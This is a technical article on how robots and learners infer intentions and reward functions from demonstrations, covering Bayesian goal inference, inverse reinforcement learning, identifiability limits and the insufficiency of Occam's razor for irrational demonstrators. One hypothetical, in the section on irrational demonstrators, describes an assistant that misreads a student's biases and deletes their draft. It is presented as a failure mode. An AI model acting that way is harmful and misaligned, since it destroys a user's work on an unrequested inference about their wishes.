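In the toy-house study, though, infants in the locked-door group saw the door open for the first time just before their turn, and the novelty may have drawn them to it. Most infants in both groups put the dog through the door at some point, and those who used both entrances in one trial always used the door first. With 16 infants in each group, the study supports the idea that infants weigh the alternatives an adult had, but doesn't prove it.

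### Movements as their own goal

A demonstrator's goal may also be the movement itself. When a dance teacher slides left, jumps and slides right, she is teaching those steps, not trying to reach a place, so a pupil who walks straight to her final position has misunderstood the demonstration.

A learner can explain any demonstration perfectly by assuming that the demonstrator's goal was the movement itself. Schachner and Carey argue that Bayes' rule keeps learners from always choosing this explanation. The prior for movement goals has to be divided among a vast number of possible movements, so each gets very little probability. A learner should infer a movement goal only if the action is clearly intentional and no ordinary goal makes it efficient.

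They tested this on adults in three experiments. In the first, 128 people watched an animated character called Tim jump, move left, return, jump and move right. Some saw him do this in an empty space, while others saw the same movements among coloured balls and boxes, where he appeared to be sorting the balls by colour. The participants then described his intention and said whether his next movement was what they had expected.

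Across the experiments, people took the movements to be the goal only if the movements seemed intentional and were not an efficient way to achieve anything else. Schachner and Carey suggest that this could explain overimitation, which is copying demonstrated steps that have no visible use. The copier may have reasonably concluded that those steps were the goal.

A robot should copy a demonstration exactly only if the movement itself is the goal. Including this explanation among the candidates lets the robot learn a dance or a ceremony, and giving it a low prior keeps the robot from treating every detour as part of the goal.

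### How much people favour simplicity

People don't always choose the more probable explanation when a simpler one is available. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, gave participants a puzzle much like Peng and Reggia's. An alien patient has two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease. When two diseases were more probable, people needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose that explanation.

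People who chose a simple but unlikely explanation also tended to overestimate how common its disease was. They no longer preferred the simpler explanation when the figures clearly supported the more complex one. Lombrozo suggests that people use simplicity to assign a prior when they lack clear information about probability. On that view, a person who prefers S before knowing how often people put drives on cabinets is guessing at its probability from its simplicity.

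Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, compared two measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of causes it contains and the number of those causes it leaves unexplained. People preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes. They did not mind extra causes in the middle of a chain if a single cause at the top accounted for them.

Minimum cardinality counts only the intentions at the top of a cover, so it is close to this second measure and nearer to human preference than minimum forest size is. However, people's preference for an explanation with a single root does not make that explanation true.

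### Rational Inverse Reasoning

Unlike in the maze experiments, a robot in a kitchen has no short list of possible goals, and calculating how efficient a demonstration was requires planning real arm movements. In Rational Inverse Reasoning, a system built by Zandonati and colleagues, a vision-language model (a neural network trained on images and text) proposes explanations, and a robot planner scores them.

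Each explanation is a short Python program. It takes the objects in a scene and returns a task for the planner, made up of conditions to achieve, the order to achieve them in, and constraints to maintain along the way. A program for "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" finds the utensils in whatever scene it receives, sorts them by size, and specifies that each goes in upright. The robot can then apply the same explanation to other utensils in another kitchen.

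The scoring applies the Boltzmann formula first to the choice of a plan, such as moving the mug straight to the coaster or pulling the coaster closer beforehand. It then applies the formula to the choice of a movement within that plan. The planner generates alternative plans that would also have met the goal, because a detour is evidence for an extra intention only if a more direct plan was available.

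To compare plans, the system draws many sample movements for each and computes

F = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × cost)), with movements that fail counted as zero.

A low F means the plan has many low-cost ways to succeed. Suppose β = 1, and 1 in 100 sampled movements for plan A succeeds, at a cost of 1, while half of those for plan B succeed, at a cost of 2. Then F is about 5.6 for A and 2.7 for B, so we expect the demonstrator to prefer B, even though A has the movement with the lowest cost.

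Another term favors specific explanations. In the mug example, if only 1 in 100 otherwise reasonable movements onto the coaster would have kept the mug upright, this term makes the demonstration 100 times as likely under the explanation that includes "without tilting it" as under the one without it. The longer explanation is then more probable unless its prior is more than 100 times lower.

After each round of scoring, the vision-language model receives feedback on which explanations scored badly and why, then generates better ones. The system's simulated tests used three rounds.

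Those tests used 35 tasks in which a person slides shapes around a flat table. Twenty-five were mainly spatial, such as moving the red circle to the top-right corner. Ten added conditions or ordering, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes if there isn't. The baseline was the same vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, revising its own proposals without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the behaviour from each system's top explanation carried out the true task in new scenes:

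| Tasks | Demonstrations | Rational Inverse Reasoning | Without the planner's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| With conditions or ordering | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

Going from one demonstration to three nearly doubled the full system's success on spatial tasks but barely helped the baseline. One would expect this from Bayes' rule, because each demonstration multiplies in another likelihood, making wrong explanations less probable. The advantage on the harder tasks is less certain, since the difference is under two standard errors.

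Zandonati and colleagues also asked 24 people to watch the same videos and describe the tasks, and kept the answers of 23. These answers were far from perfect. The system identified the intended task more often with three demonstrations than people did with one. Its five best explanations included the intended task about as often as people's single answers were right.

The system then found the right explanation for three of four long sorting and tidying tasks on a real robot arm, with either one or three demonstrations. The versions without the planner's scores found none. In new scenes, the full system's planned behaviour met the true goal 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Removing the planner's scores cut the rate after three demonstrations to 10%.

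These percentages measure only the robot's plans. The arm also missed or dropped objects when it carried them out. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often the method would find the right explanation on other tasks, but the size of the drop in the percentages suggests that the scoring contributed a good deal.

### Where the priors come from

The prior odds of 20 to 1 in the switch example are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. In the case with a free hand, S and T would be equally probable at prior odds of 90 to 1 in favor of S, and S would be more probable at any higher odds. A developer with recordings of ordinary work could estimate the odds by counting how often people put drives down for each reason, but without recordings someone has to guess.

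People seem to rely on priors most for the kind of intention that matters here. In *What Are They Up To?*, Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011) showed participants film clips of a hand handling blocks that ended before the action was complete. In one experiment, participants judged whether the hand was about to lift, rotate or move a block. In another, they judged which shape a series of such movements was building. The researchers made one answer more common than the others so that participants would come to expect it.

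These expectations affected judgements of the overall purpose more than judgements of a single movement. They also mattered more when the hand belonged to a player who could cooperate with someone else or refuse. Chambon and colleagues had predicted this, since the same movements can serve many purposes and watching them more closely doesn't reveal which. The same movements also fit both S and T, so recording them more precisely is unlikely to correct a robot's poor prior.

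A learner can get some of its prior from other demonstrations. Baker and colleagues calculated how well each kind of goal explained all the routes in an experiment combined. Goals that can change explained the routes best in the first two experiments, and goals with a stop on the way did so in the third, which matches what people appeared to assume. A robot that has watched a technician twenty times could likewise learn whether she tends to add steps for their own sake.

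In Rational Inverse Reasoning, most of the prior comes from the vision-language model that proposes the explanations. An explanation that the model never proposes has no chance, however well it fits. The scores can optionally include a further preference for short programs. Nobody can read off the odds that the model implicitly gave to S and T, so a bad prior is hard to find and correct.

Movement costs can also include a preference for simplicity. In the simulated tests, each grasp added 80 to the cost of a movement, partly to discourage explanations that matched a demonstration only by adding many pick-and-place steps. This penalty acts partly as a parsimony criterion, with a weight that the developers chose.

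### How the answer depends on assumed rationality

The rationality parameter can change the result as much as the prior. The next table recalculates the free-hand scene for several values of β, keeping the prior odds at 20 to 1 and the likelihood under T at 0.9:

| β | Likelihood of the detour under S | Probability of S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 51% |
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 18% |
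| 3 | 0.0025 | 5% |

Every row uses the same recording. A learner that expects a careless demonstrator treats the detour as a slip and keeps S, while one that expects a very efficient demonstrator treats it as deliberate and switches to T.

No single value of β is right for everyone. In the first, second and third maze experiments, the best model in each matched people's judgements most closely when β was 2, 0.5 and 5, respectively. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second value was low partly because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. Zandonati and colleagues fixed β at 0.5 for plans and 1 for movements throughout the simulated tests. If a learner doesn't know what mistakes its teacher makes, its problem is harder than choosing a value of β.

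The method also takes far more computation than a parsimony criterion. An ordinary planner can stop at the first movement that works, but scoring an explanation requires sampling many movements for each of several plans, including plans that nobody carried out. Zandonati and colleagues made this practical by running the samples in parallel on graphics processors and reusing them across explanations.

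Once the costs are known, recalculating the posterior at several values of β takes comparatively little computation and shows which conclusions depend on the assumed value. If the drive needs both hands, S and T require the same three steps, so changing β affects both likelihoods about equally and the probability of S stays close to 95%. If one hand is free, the favoured explanation changes between β = 1.5 and β = 2.3, so a learner with no good reason to prefer either value shouldn't treat the intention as known.

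## Reward functions as explanations

CERIL listed 8,192 explanations for one block demonstration, but when the explanation is a reward function, there are infinitely many candidates. The reward function for explanation S gave a score of one whenever the switch was in the desired position, but any other positive number would lead to the same behaviour. Because the learner can't list every candidate and eliminate some, it needs a mathematical condition that describes the whole set and a rule for picking one member.

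### The condition for a fitting reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out such a condition for Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made over time. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action a, a table Pₐ of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

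Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, and let P₁ be the table for the action she chooses in each state. Her policy is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every other action a and in every state,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is a list with one reward per state, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward she can expect from there if she keeps to her policy. Multiplying this by P₁ − Pₐ gives the difference between the expected value of the next state after her action and after a. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition from the fact that the current state's reward is the same whatever she does, so it drops out of the comparison.

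In a simple example, a switch has two states, right and wrong, and two actions, one that sets it to each state. The demonstrator always sets it to right. The reward functions that explain this behaviour are all those with R(right) ≥ R(wrong).

A reward of zero in both states also satisfies the condition, because every policy is then optimal, including hers. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. Because of it, a reward function can fit the demonstration without being informative.

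### Large margins and small rewards

Ng and Russell proposed two rules for choosing among the rewards that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes one in which the learner looks for the reward that gives the largest margin, meaning the difference in quality between the demonstrator's action and the next best action. The size of rewards also needs an upper limit, since the learner could otherwise keep increasing the margin by scaling up every reward.

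The other rule subtracts a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the rewards. This parsimony criterion pushes the learner towards a reward function that is zero in most states, and λ sets how strongly. The two rules together give a problem that standard linear programming software can solve.

In the two-state example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the margin rule assigns 1 to right and −1 to wrong. Each unit of reward adds two to the total margin, one for each state, and adds λ to the penalty. The penalty changes nothing if λ is below 2, but if λ is above 2, it weights simplicity so heavily that the best choice is zero for both states. The rules were supposed to exclude this useless answer, which implies that the demonstrator wanted nothing.

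The penalty also depends on how the developer describes the world. Suppose the switch has two positions and the drive can be in the hand, on the cabinet, in the slot or in the bin, which makes eight states. The reward for S is one in the four states where the switch is right, so its size is 4. A reward that is one only when both the switch is right and the drive is in the hand has size 1, and it also makes the three recorded actions optimal. If the learner has only the recording, the penalty favours this narrower reward, and in a new scene the robot would press the switch and then pull the drive out of its slot.

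Ng and Russell also described a method that scores states by weighted features, such as "the switch is right" and "the drive is in the hand". S then needs one weight and the narrower purpose needs at least two, so a penalty on the weights would favour S. This result depends on the encoding, as counts of intentions did.

The feature-based method works from recordings instead of a complete policy. It starts with a random policy and finds weights under which the demonstrator does better than that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison set and repeats. In 2024 lecture slides, a Brown University lecturer calls the procedure an important first step but not very practical.

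### Maximum entropy

Real demonstrators are rarely optimal. A taxi driver who sometimes takes a slow road may be optimal only under a degenerate reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead looks for a probability distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrator's behaviour on average.

Their method describes each path by its feature counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. It averages these counts over the demonstrations and requires the learner's expected counts to match. Abbeel and Ng had shown earlier that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a learner with the same average counts earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are.

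Many distributions can match the same averages, however. Suppose that three routes lead to the airport. Route A has no turns, B has one and C has two, and a driver averages half a turn per trip. All three of these distributions fit:

| Distribution | Route A | Route B | Route C | Average turns | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses C | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Never uses B | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.5 | 0.56 |
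| Maximum entropy | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. An average of half a turn gives no reason to think that the driver avoids B or C entirely, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy. It adds no preference beyond what the averages require. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution always has the form

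P(path) = exp(θ · f) ÷ Z

where f is the path's list of feature counts, θ is the list of weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, θ is about −0.83, so each extra turn multiplies a route's probability by about 0.43.

To find θ, the learner can start at zero, where all three routes are equally likely and the expected number of turns is one. The driver averaged only half a turn, so the learner lowers the weight on turns. It keeps adjusting θ by the difference between the observed and expected counts until they match. A city has too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the driver would pass through each state.

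Ziebart and colleagues identified two ambiguities in earlier methods. One policy can be optimal for many reward functions, and many distributions over behaviour can match the same feature counts. Maximum entropy removes the second ambiguity. It also rules out zero weights in the airport example, since those would predict one turn per trip. But different rewards can still produce the same distribution. If every turn in this town also adds a mile to the route, the learner can put the whole weight of −0.83 on turns or on miles, or split it between them. These choices lead to different routes in a town where the straight route is the longer one.

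The method also ignores anything the features leave out. If the driver uses only A and C, the learner will still predict that she takes B on more than a quarter of her trips, because it uses only the average number of turns, not the routes she took.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each path with 22 feature counts. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points.

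| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice of each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Lowest-cost route, using the action model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement was statistically significant but small. Part of the difference from the action model comes from how that model treats forks in the road. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good paths connect two points, but two share their first road. The Boltzmann model, applied to one action at a time, gives the separate path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each path a third.

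The taxi test measures how well a model predicts routes in the city where it was trained. The destinations varied, so the test gives some indication of whether the weights carry over to other trips, but the roads stayed the same. A model whose weights represented a dislike of turns as a dislike of distance could have predicted the routes just as well.

The 2008 method handles actions with uncertain outcomes only approximately. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles them properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

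### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

More demonstrations give a better estimate of what the demonstrator does in each state. But even a perfect estimate doesn't determine her reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for a demonstrator who seeks high reward but keeps some randomness in her choices, to a degree set by a number λ (unrelated to the penalty above). If π(a | s) is the probability that she chooses action a in state s, then the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

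R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

and the learner can choose any function v it likes. Each choice gives a different reward function that produces exactly the same policy.

The function v gives the value of being in each state. A person may press a switch because she enjoys pressing it or because she wants what comes afterwards, and her choices reveal only the sum of the immediate reward and the value of the future. Cao and colleagues also show how to count how much of the reward function her choices leave undetermined. With eight states and three actions, a reward function consists of 24 numbers. The three action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy provides only 16 independent numbers, leaving eight undetermined. Watching her in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine the reward function except for an added constant.

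Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended this analysis to several kinds of data. They call a reward function partially identifiable when unlimited data narrow down the possibilities but leave more than one. Perfect demonstrations leave more reward functions possible than demonstrations with Boltzmann-style mistakes, where the demonstrator sometimes picks worse actions, but less often the worse they are. Perfect demonstrations show only which actions are best. The frequency of each mistake also shows how much worse the demonstrator considers that action, provided her mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

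Demonstrations provide even less information about the rewards in states that the demonstrator never enters. In the switch example, the three recorded actions pass through four of the eight states above. If the demonstrator is a perfect planner, the rewards in the other four can take almost any value, as long as they aren't high enough to make going there worthwhile.

Much of this uncertainty may be harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it matters only if rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. For a Boltzmann demonstrator whose choices the learner knows in every state, they prove that exactly two kinds of change to the reward are undetectable. Only one of these is safe to ignore when the robot moves to a new environment.

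### Potential shaping

The safe change is potential shaping. It replaces a reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task has ended. Entering a state with a high Φ earns a bonus, and leaving it costs the same amount after discounting. Over a whole path the bonuses and costs cancel, apart from a term that depends only on where the path began.

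For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 when the drive is on the cabinet and zero otherwise. Putting the drive down adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward. Pressing the switch while the drive stays on the cabinet adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and picking the drive up adds −10. With discounting, the total is

9 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−10) = 0

A robot that maximises this reward function will behave exactly as under explanation S, although someone who read the function would see a large bonus for putting the drive on the cabinet and conclude that the learner had chosen explanation T. To compare two reward functions, a developer therefore has to compare the behaviour they lead to, since the numbers alone can mislead.

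Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes the optimal policy, even if the effects of actions change. But the robot must use the same discount factor. If it planned with γ = 0.5 but kept the bonuses above, the detour would earn 9 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 6, and the robot would probably put the drive down for no reason.

### Redistribution among outcomes

The other undetectable change moves reward between the states that an action might lead to, while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose a robot can drop a drive down a chute, which sends it to tray A or tray B with equal chance, or place the drive by hand for a certain reward of 0.5. One reward function gives 1 for either tray, and another gives 2 for tray A and 0 for tray B. The chute's expected reward is 1 under both functions, so a demonstrator with either one would prefer it to placing the drive by hand.

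Watching for mistakes doesn't help, because a Boltzmann demonstrator's choices depend on the same averages. At β = 1, she would use the chute 62% of the time under either reward function, so the learner couldn't distinguish the two even with more demonstrations.

Now suppose that the chute wears down and sends only 10% of drives to tray A:

| Reward for A and B | Chute at 50% A | Chute at 10% A | Best action at 50% | Best action at 10% |
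|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | Chute | Chute |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Chute | Place by hand |

The robot should keep using the chute if the demonstrator cares only that the drive reaches a tray, but it should stop if she wants the drive in tray A. The robot could not have learned which she wants from anything she did with the old chute.

The possible error has no upper limit. A reward of −122.75 for A and 124.75 for B also averages 1 on the old chute, but it averages 100 on the worn one. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's effects change, reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected reward in the new environment.

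They note that this result relies on rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Attaching rewards only to the current state and action doesn't remove the problem in the chute example, because the robot would collect the same rewards one step later, once the drive was in a tray. The demonstrator's choice between the chute and her hand would still reveal only the average of those rewards.

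This weakens one of the main arguments for learning rewards. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, Ng and Russell described the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The true reward function may well deserve that description, but a learner has only a reward that fits the demonstrations. That reward may not transfer to a robot with another arm or a weaker grip, because changing the robot changes what actions do, just as the worn chute does.

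A size penalty would exclude the extreme numbers but wouldn't separate the two original rewards, because 1 + 1 and 2 + 0 both have a size of 2. Penalising the number of states with any reward favours putting all the reward on one tray. Penalising the sum of squares favours equal rewards, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². All three are ways of preferring simpler rewards, and the choice among them determines what the robot does when the chute wears down.

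Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, also start from the fact that rewards that fit may lead to different policies in a new setting. They argue that the learner therefore needs a criterion for choosing a policy, and they propose an "average" one. An average still depends on which rewards it includes. In the chute example, suppose the learner allows only non-negative rewards that add up to 2 and treats every split as equally likely. The chute is then the better action under 81% of the splits. If the learner lets tray A's reward range from −9 to 11, the figure falls to 53%.

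### Likely motives from a language model

A person watching the demonstrator would probably use their knowledge of what people generally want to guess why she used the chute. Researchers have tried to get this kind of knowledge from language models. Zandonati and colleagues had one propose programs, and *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses one to decide how an existing reward function should apply to objects it has never covered.

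They give the example of a person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop. A robot might learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. Both purposes fit the demonstrations, but they call for different behavior when the robot carries scissors past a laptop or a glass of water past a phone.

GIFT first learns a reward function by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, using features such as the gripper's distance from each object. It then gives GPT-4o, a language model, descriptions of the person's demonstrations alongside other movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. The model's task is to describe the higher-level purpose that explains the difference.

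When the robot encounters new objects, GPT-4o uses this statement to match each one to a demonstration object that served the same purpose, or marks it as irrelevant. If the person packed a paintbrush and the inferred purpose is "pack art supplies", a lump of modelling clay is treated as a paintbrush. The robot then scores its options with the original reward function, so it needs no retraining.

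Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks for a robot arm, with more than 50 objects in total and different objects for training and testing. The tasks were carrying a mug, sweeping items away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. For the backpack and the drawer, they tried two purposes each, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. Using 250 pairs of movements per scene, they measured how often each method picked the one the person would prefer.

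On all four tasks, GIFT did better than matching objects by appearance, matching them by the similarity of their descriptions, or asking GPT-4o to match them without an inferred purpose. It beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. Matching by appearance or description tended to treat a toothbrush or a broomstick as a paintbrush and to miss the clay. Without an inferred purpose, GPT-4o often rejected relevant objects, which suggests that the demonstrations contributed something beyond general knowledge.

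In a smaller test on a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone over the distracting alternatives. The test covered two of the tasks and used sets of four candidate movements.

The researchers wrote the reward functions that produced the simulated demonstrations, and these reflected ordinary purposes. A language model should be good at guessing a purpose like packing art supplies, but the results don't show how well it would guess an unusual one, such as packing only things with wooden handles.

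The prompt also favors general explanations. It is worded to elicit a higher-level purpose, so GPT-4o tends to return "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics" instead of "avoid coffee above a laptop". The Bayesian Occam's razor favors the narrower explanation, because someone packing art supplies in general would probably not have chosen paintbrushes every time. If the person wanted only paintbrushes, GIFT would still put clay in her bag. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model can choose the wrong level of generality and that GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or abstain when unsure. They suggest having it ask the user.

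GIFT leaves the numbers in the learned reward function unchanged. A robot can use it to determine which new objects to treat like the old ones, but in the chute example the drive and the trays are the same as before and only the odds have changed.

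## When the demonstrator may be irrational

A graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts writing a month before the deadline, and still misses it because they underestimated the work. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* to show how a wrong assumption about how people plan can mislead a learner. A learner that assumes people care too much about the near future may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A program trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

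Every method of inferring rewards described so far assumes something about how the demonstrator plans, usually that she acts optimally or makes random mistakes described by the Boltzmann formula. But people also make systematic mistakes. A learner that doesn't know these mistakes in advance has to infer both them and the demonstrator's goals from the same actions.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) work out what follows when the learner assumes nothing about how the demonstrator plans. They define a planner as a function p that maps a reward function R to a policy. The planner contains all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and false beliefs. An explanation is a pair (p, R), and it fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

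When the demonstrator in the switch example has a free hand, at least three pairs fit her actions:

| Planner | What the reward function values | Putting the drive down was |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | The switch being set and the drive resting on the cabinet | A goal |
| Plans well | The switch being set and the drive not being dropped | A means, because a one-handed grip is risky |
| Overlooks her free hand | The switch being set | A mistake |

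A robot should act differently in each case. If resting the drive on the cabinet was a goal, the robot should do it even when the drive starts in its slot. If it was a means, the robot should do it only when its own grip is insecure. If it was a mistake, the robot should press the switch with its free gripper.

More demonstrations alone don't determine which explanation is correct. Suppose the demonstrator starts with empty hands next time and only presses the switch. A learner that assumes she plans well can now rule out the first pair. A learner that doesn't assume this can keep the same reward function and add a flaw to the planner, so that she forgets about the cabinet whenever her hands are empty.

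Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner has unlimited data, including the demonstrator's policy π, which specifies what the demonstrator would do in every state. Every reward function still fits this data, because it can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function the planner is given.

The potential loss is large. Regret is the gap between what the best policy would earn under the true reward function and what the learner's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the learner follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

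The reason is that every reward function R has an opposite, −R. Suppose that 10 points separate the best and worst policies under R, and that no other reward function has a wider gap. If the learner's policy is 5 or more points below the best, its regret under R is at least 5. Otherwise, it is more than 5 points above the worst. The worst policy under R is the best under −R, so the learner's regret under −R is more than 5.

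### Three degenerate explanations

The usual way out of such results is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. A planner with a special flaw for empty hands looks contrived, so perhaps a learner that penalises complexity would reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails because some useless pairs are very simple. They describe three:

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot serving this reward would do |
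|---|---|---|
| Returns π and ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Avoid doing what she does |

The second planner looks only one step ahead, but it is still perfectly rational here because the reward function assigns reward to the demonstrated action in every state. The third planner is perfectly irrational because it always gets the least reward it can.

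In the second pair, the movement is its own goal. Schachner and Carey gave such goals a low prior because there are so many possible movements. A penalty on description length doesn't have that effect, because although the full list of actions may be long, it can be described briefly as "do exactly what someone setting the switch would do".

### Measuring simplicity by program length

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

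Program length depends on the programming language, much as a count of intentions depends on who wrote the knowledge base. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those in which a few simple conversions add at most c bits to the length of any pair. They prove that, in the remaining languages, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits.

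The proof builds each degenerate pair from the simplest fitting pair. It starts with a program of length K, the shortest that outputs a fitting pair (p, R). One added instruction applies p to R, which produces π. Another creates a planner that always returns π and pairs it with a reward of zero. The new program outputs the first degenerate pair and has length at most K + c. For the second pair, the program instead uses π to define a reward for following π and pairs that reward with the one-step planner. Reversing the signs gives the third.

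If the simplest pair took a million bits and c were 200, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,200 bits. The proof depends heavily on its definition of a reasonable language, but the requirement is ordinary, since each conversion takes only a few lines in common programming languages.

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if (p, R) is the correct pair, (−p, −R) produces the same policy. The two pairs also have nearly the same complexity, because a program that looks for the highest reward is about as long as one that looks for the lowest. Simplicity can therefore barely distinguish someone who wants the switch set from someone who wants the opposite and always fails.

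Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Adding running time to program length doesn't help, because the planner that ignores rewards only has to run π, so it is fast as well as short. Penalising only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair keeps one of them trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the two parts to be about equally complex, but a learner could satisfy this requirement by using the first degenerate pair in half of the states and the second in the rest.

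### Is the correct explanation more complex?

The theorem shows that bad explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than these bad ones, but they support this with informal arguments rather than a proof.

Human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details.

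They also argue that behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake. People disagree about this across and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The correct pair therefore seems to contain information that the policy lacks. Finally, nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

These arguments are incomplete. Human behaviour is also complex, so any program that reproduces it must be long. The correct pair could be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because a program would have to build them from the correct one.

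A common prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of program length, so a small difference in length can be decisive. If the correct pair were the simplest and a degenerate pair took 200 more bits, the correct pair would be 2²⁰⁰ times as probable, even though both would be within a constant of the minimum length.

The informal arguments also seem to prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, which also allows degenerate explanations. For example, the laws could be a list of everything that happens, with no initial conditions needed. This explanation is only slightly longer than the simplest one, since it can use the simplest one to generate the list. The true laws are complicated and physicists haven't finished finding them, but few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

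One answer is that people need different things from an explanation in physics than from an explanation of someone's preferences. Two physical theories that always predict the same events are equally good for prediction, but two explanations of a person's behaviour can predict the same actions and imply opposite ways of helping. *preferences as an instinctive stance* says that we ascribe preferences in order to satisfy them, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett's similar "intentional stance" is for predicting behaviour. The contrast with physics isn't complete, though, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions, and that depends on how they separate laws from conditions.

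A stronger answer is that the correct pair determines how far the demonstrator's actions fall short of her goals in every state. A program for the correct pair must therefore be nearly as long as the shortest program that outputs both her policy and these errors. If no short calculation can derive the errors from the policy, the correct pair is substantially more complex than the policy, and the degenerate pairs are simpler.

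The disagreement is about whether such a calculation exists. Nobody has found one, which is some evidence that none exists, but the conjecture remains unproved. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the correct pair is near the minimum, its negation will be too.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that the learner cannot derive from observing behaviour. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

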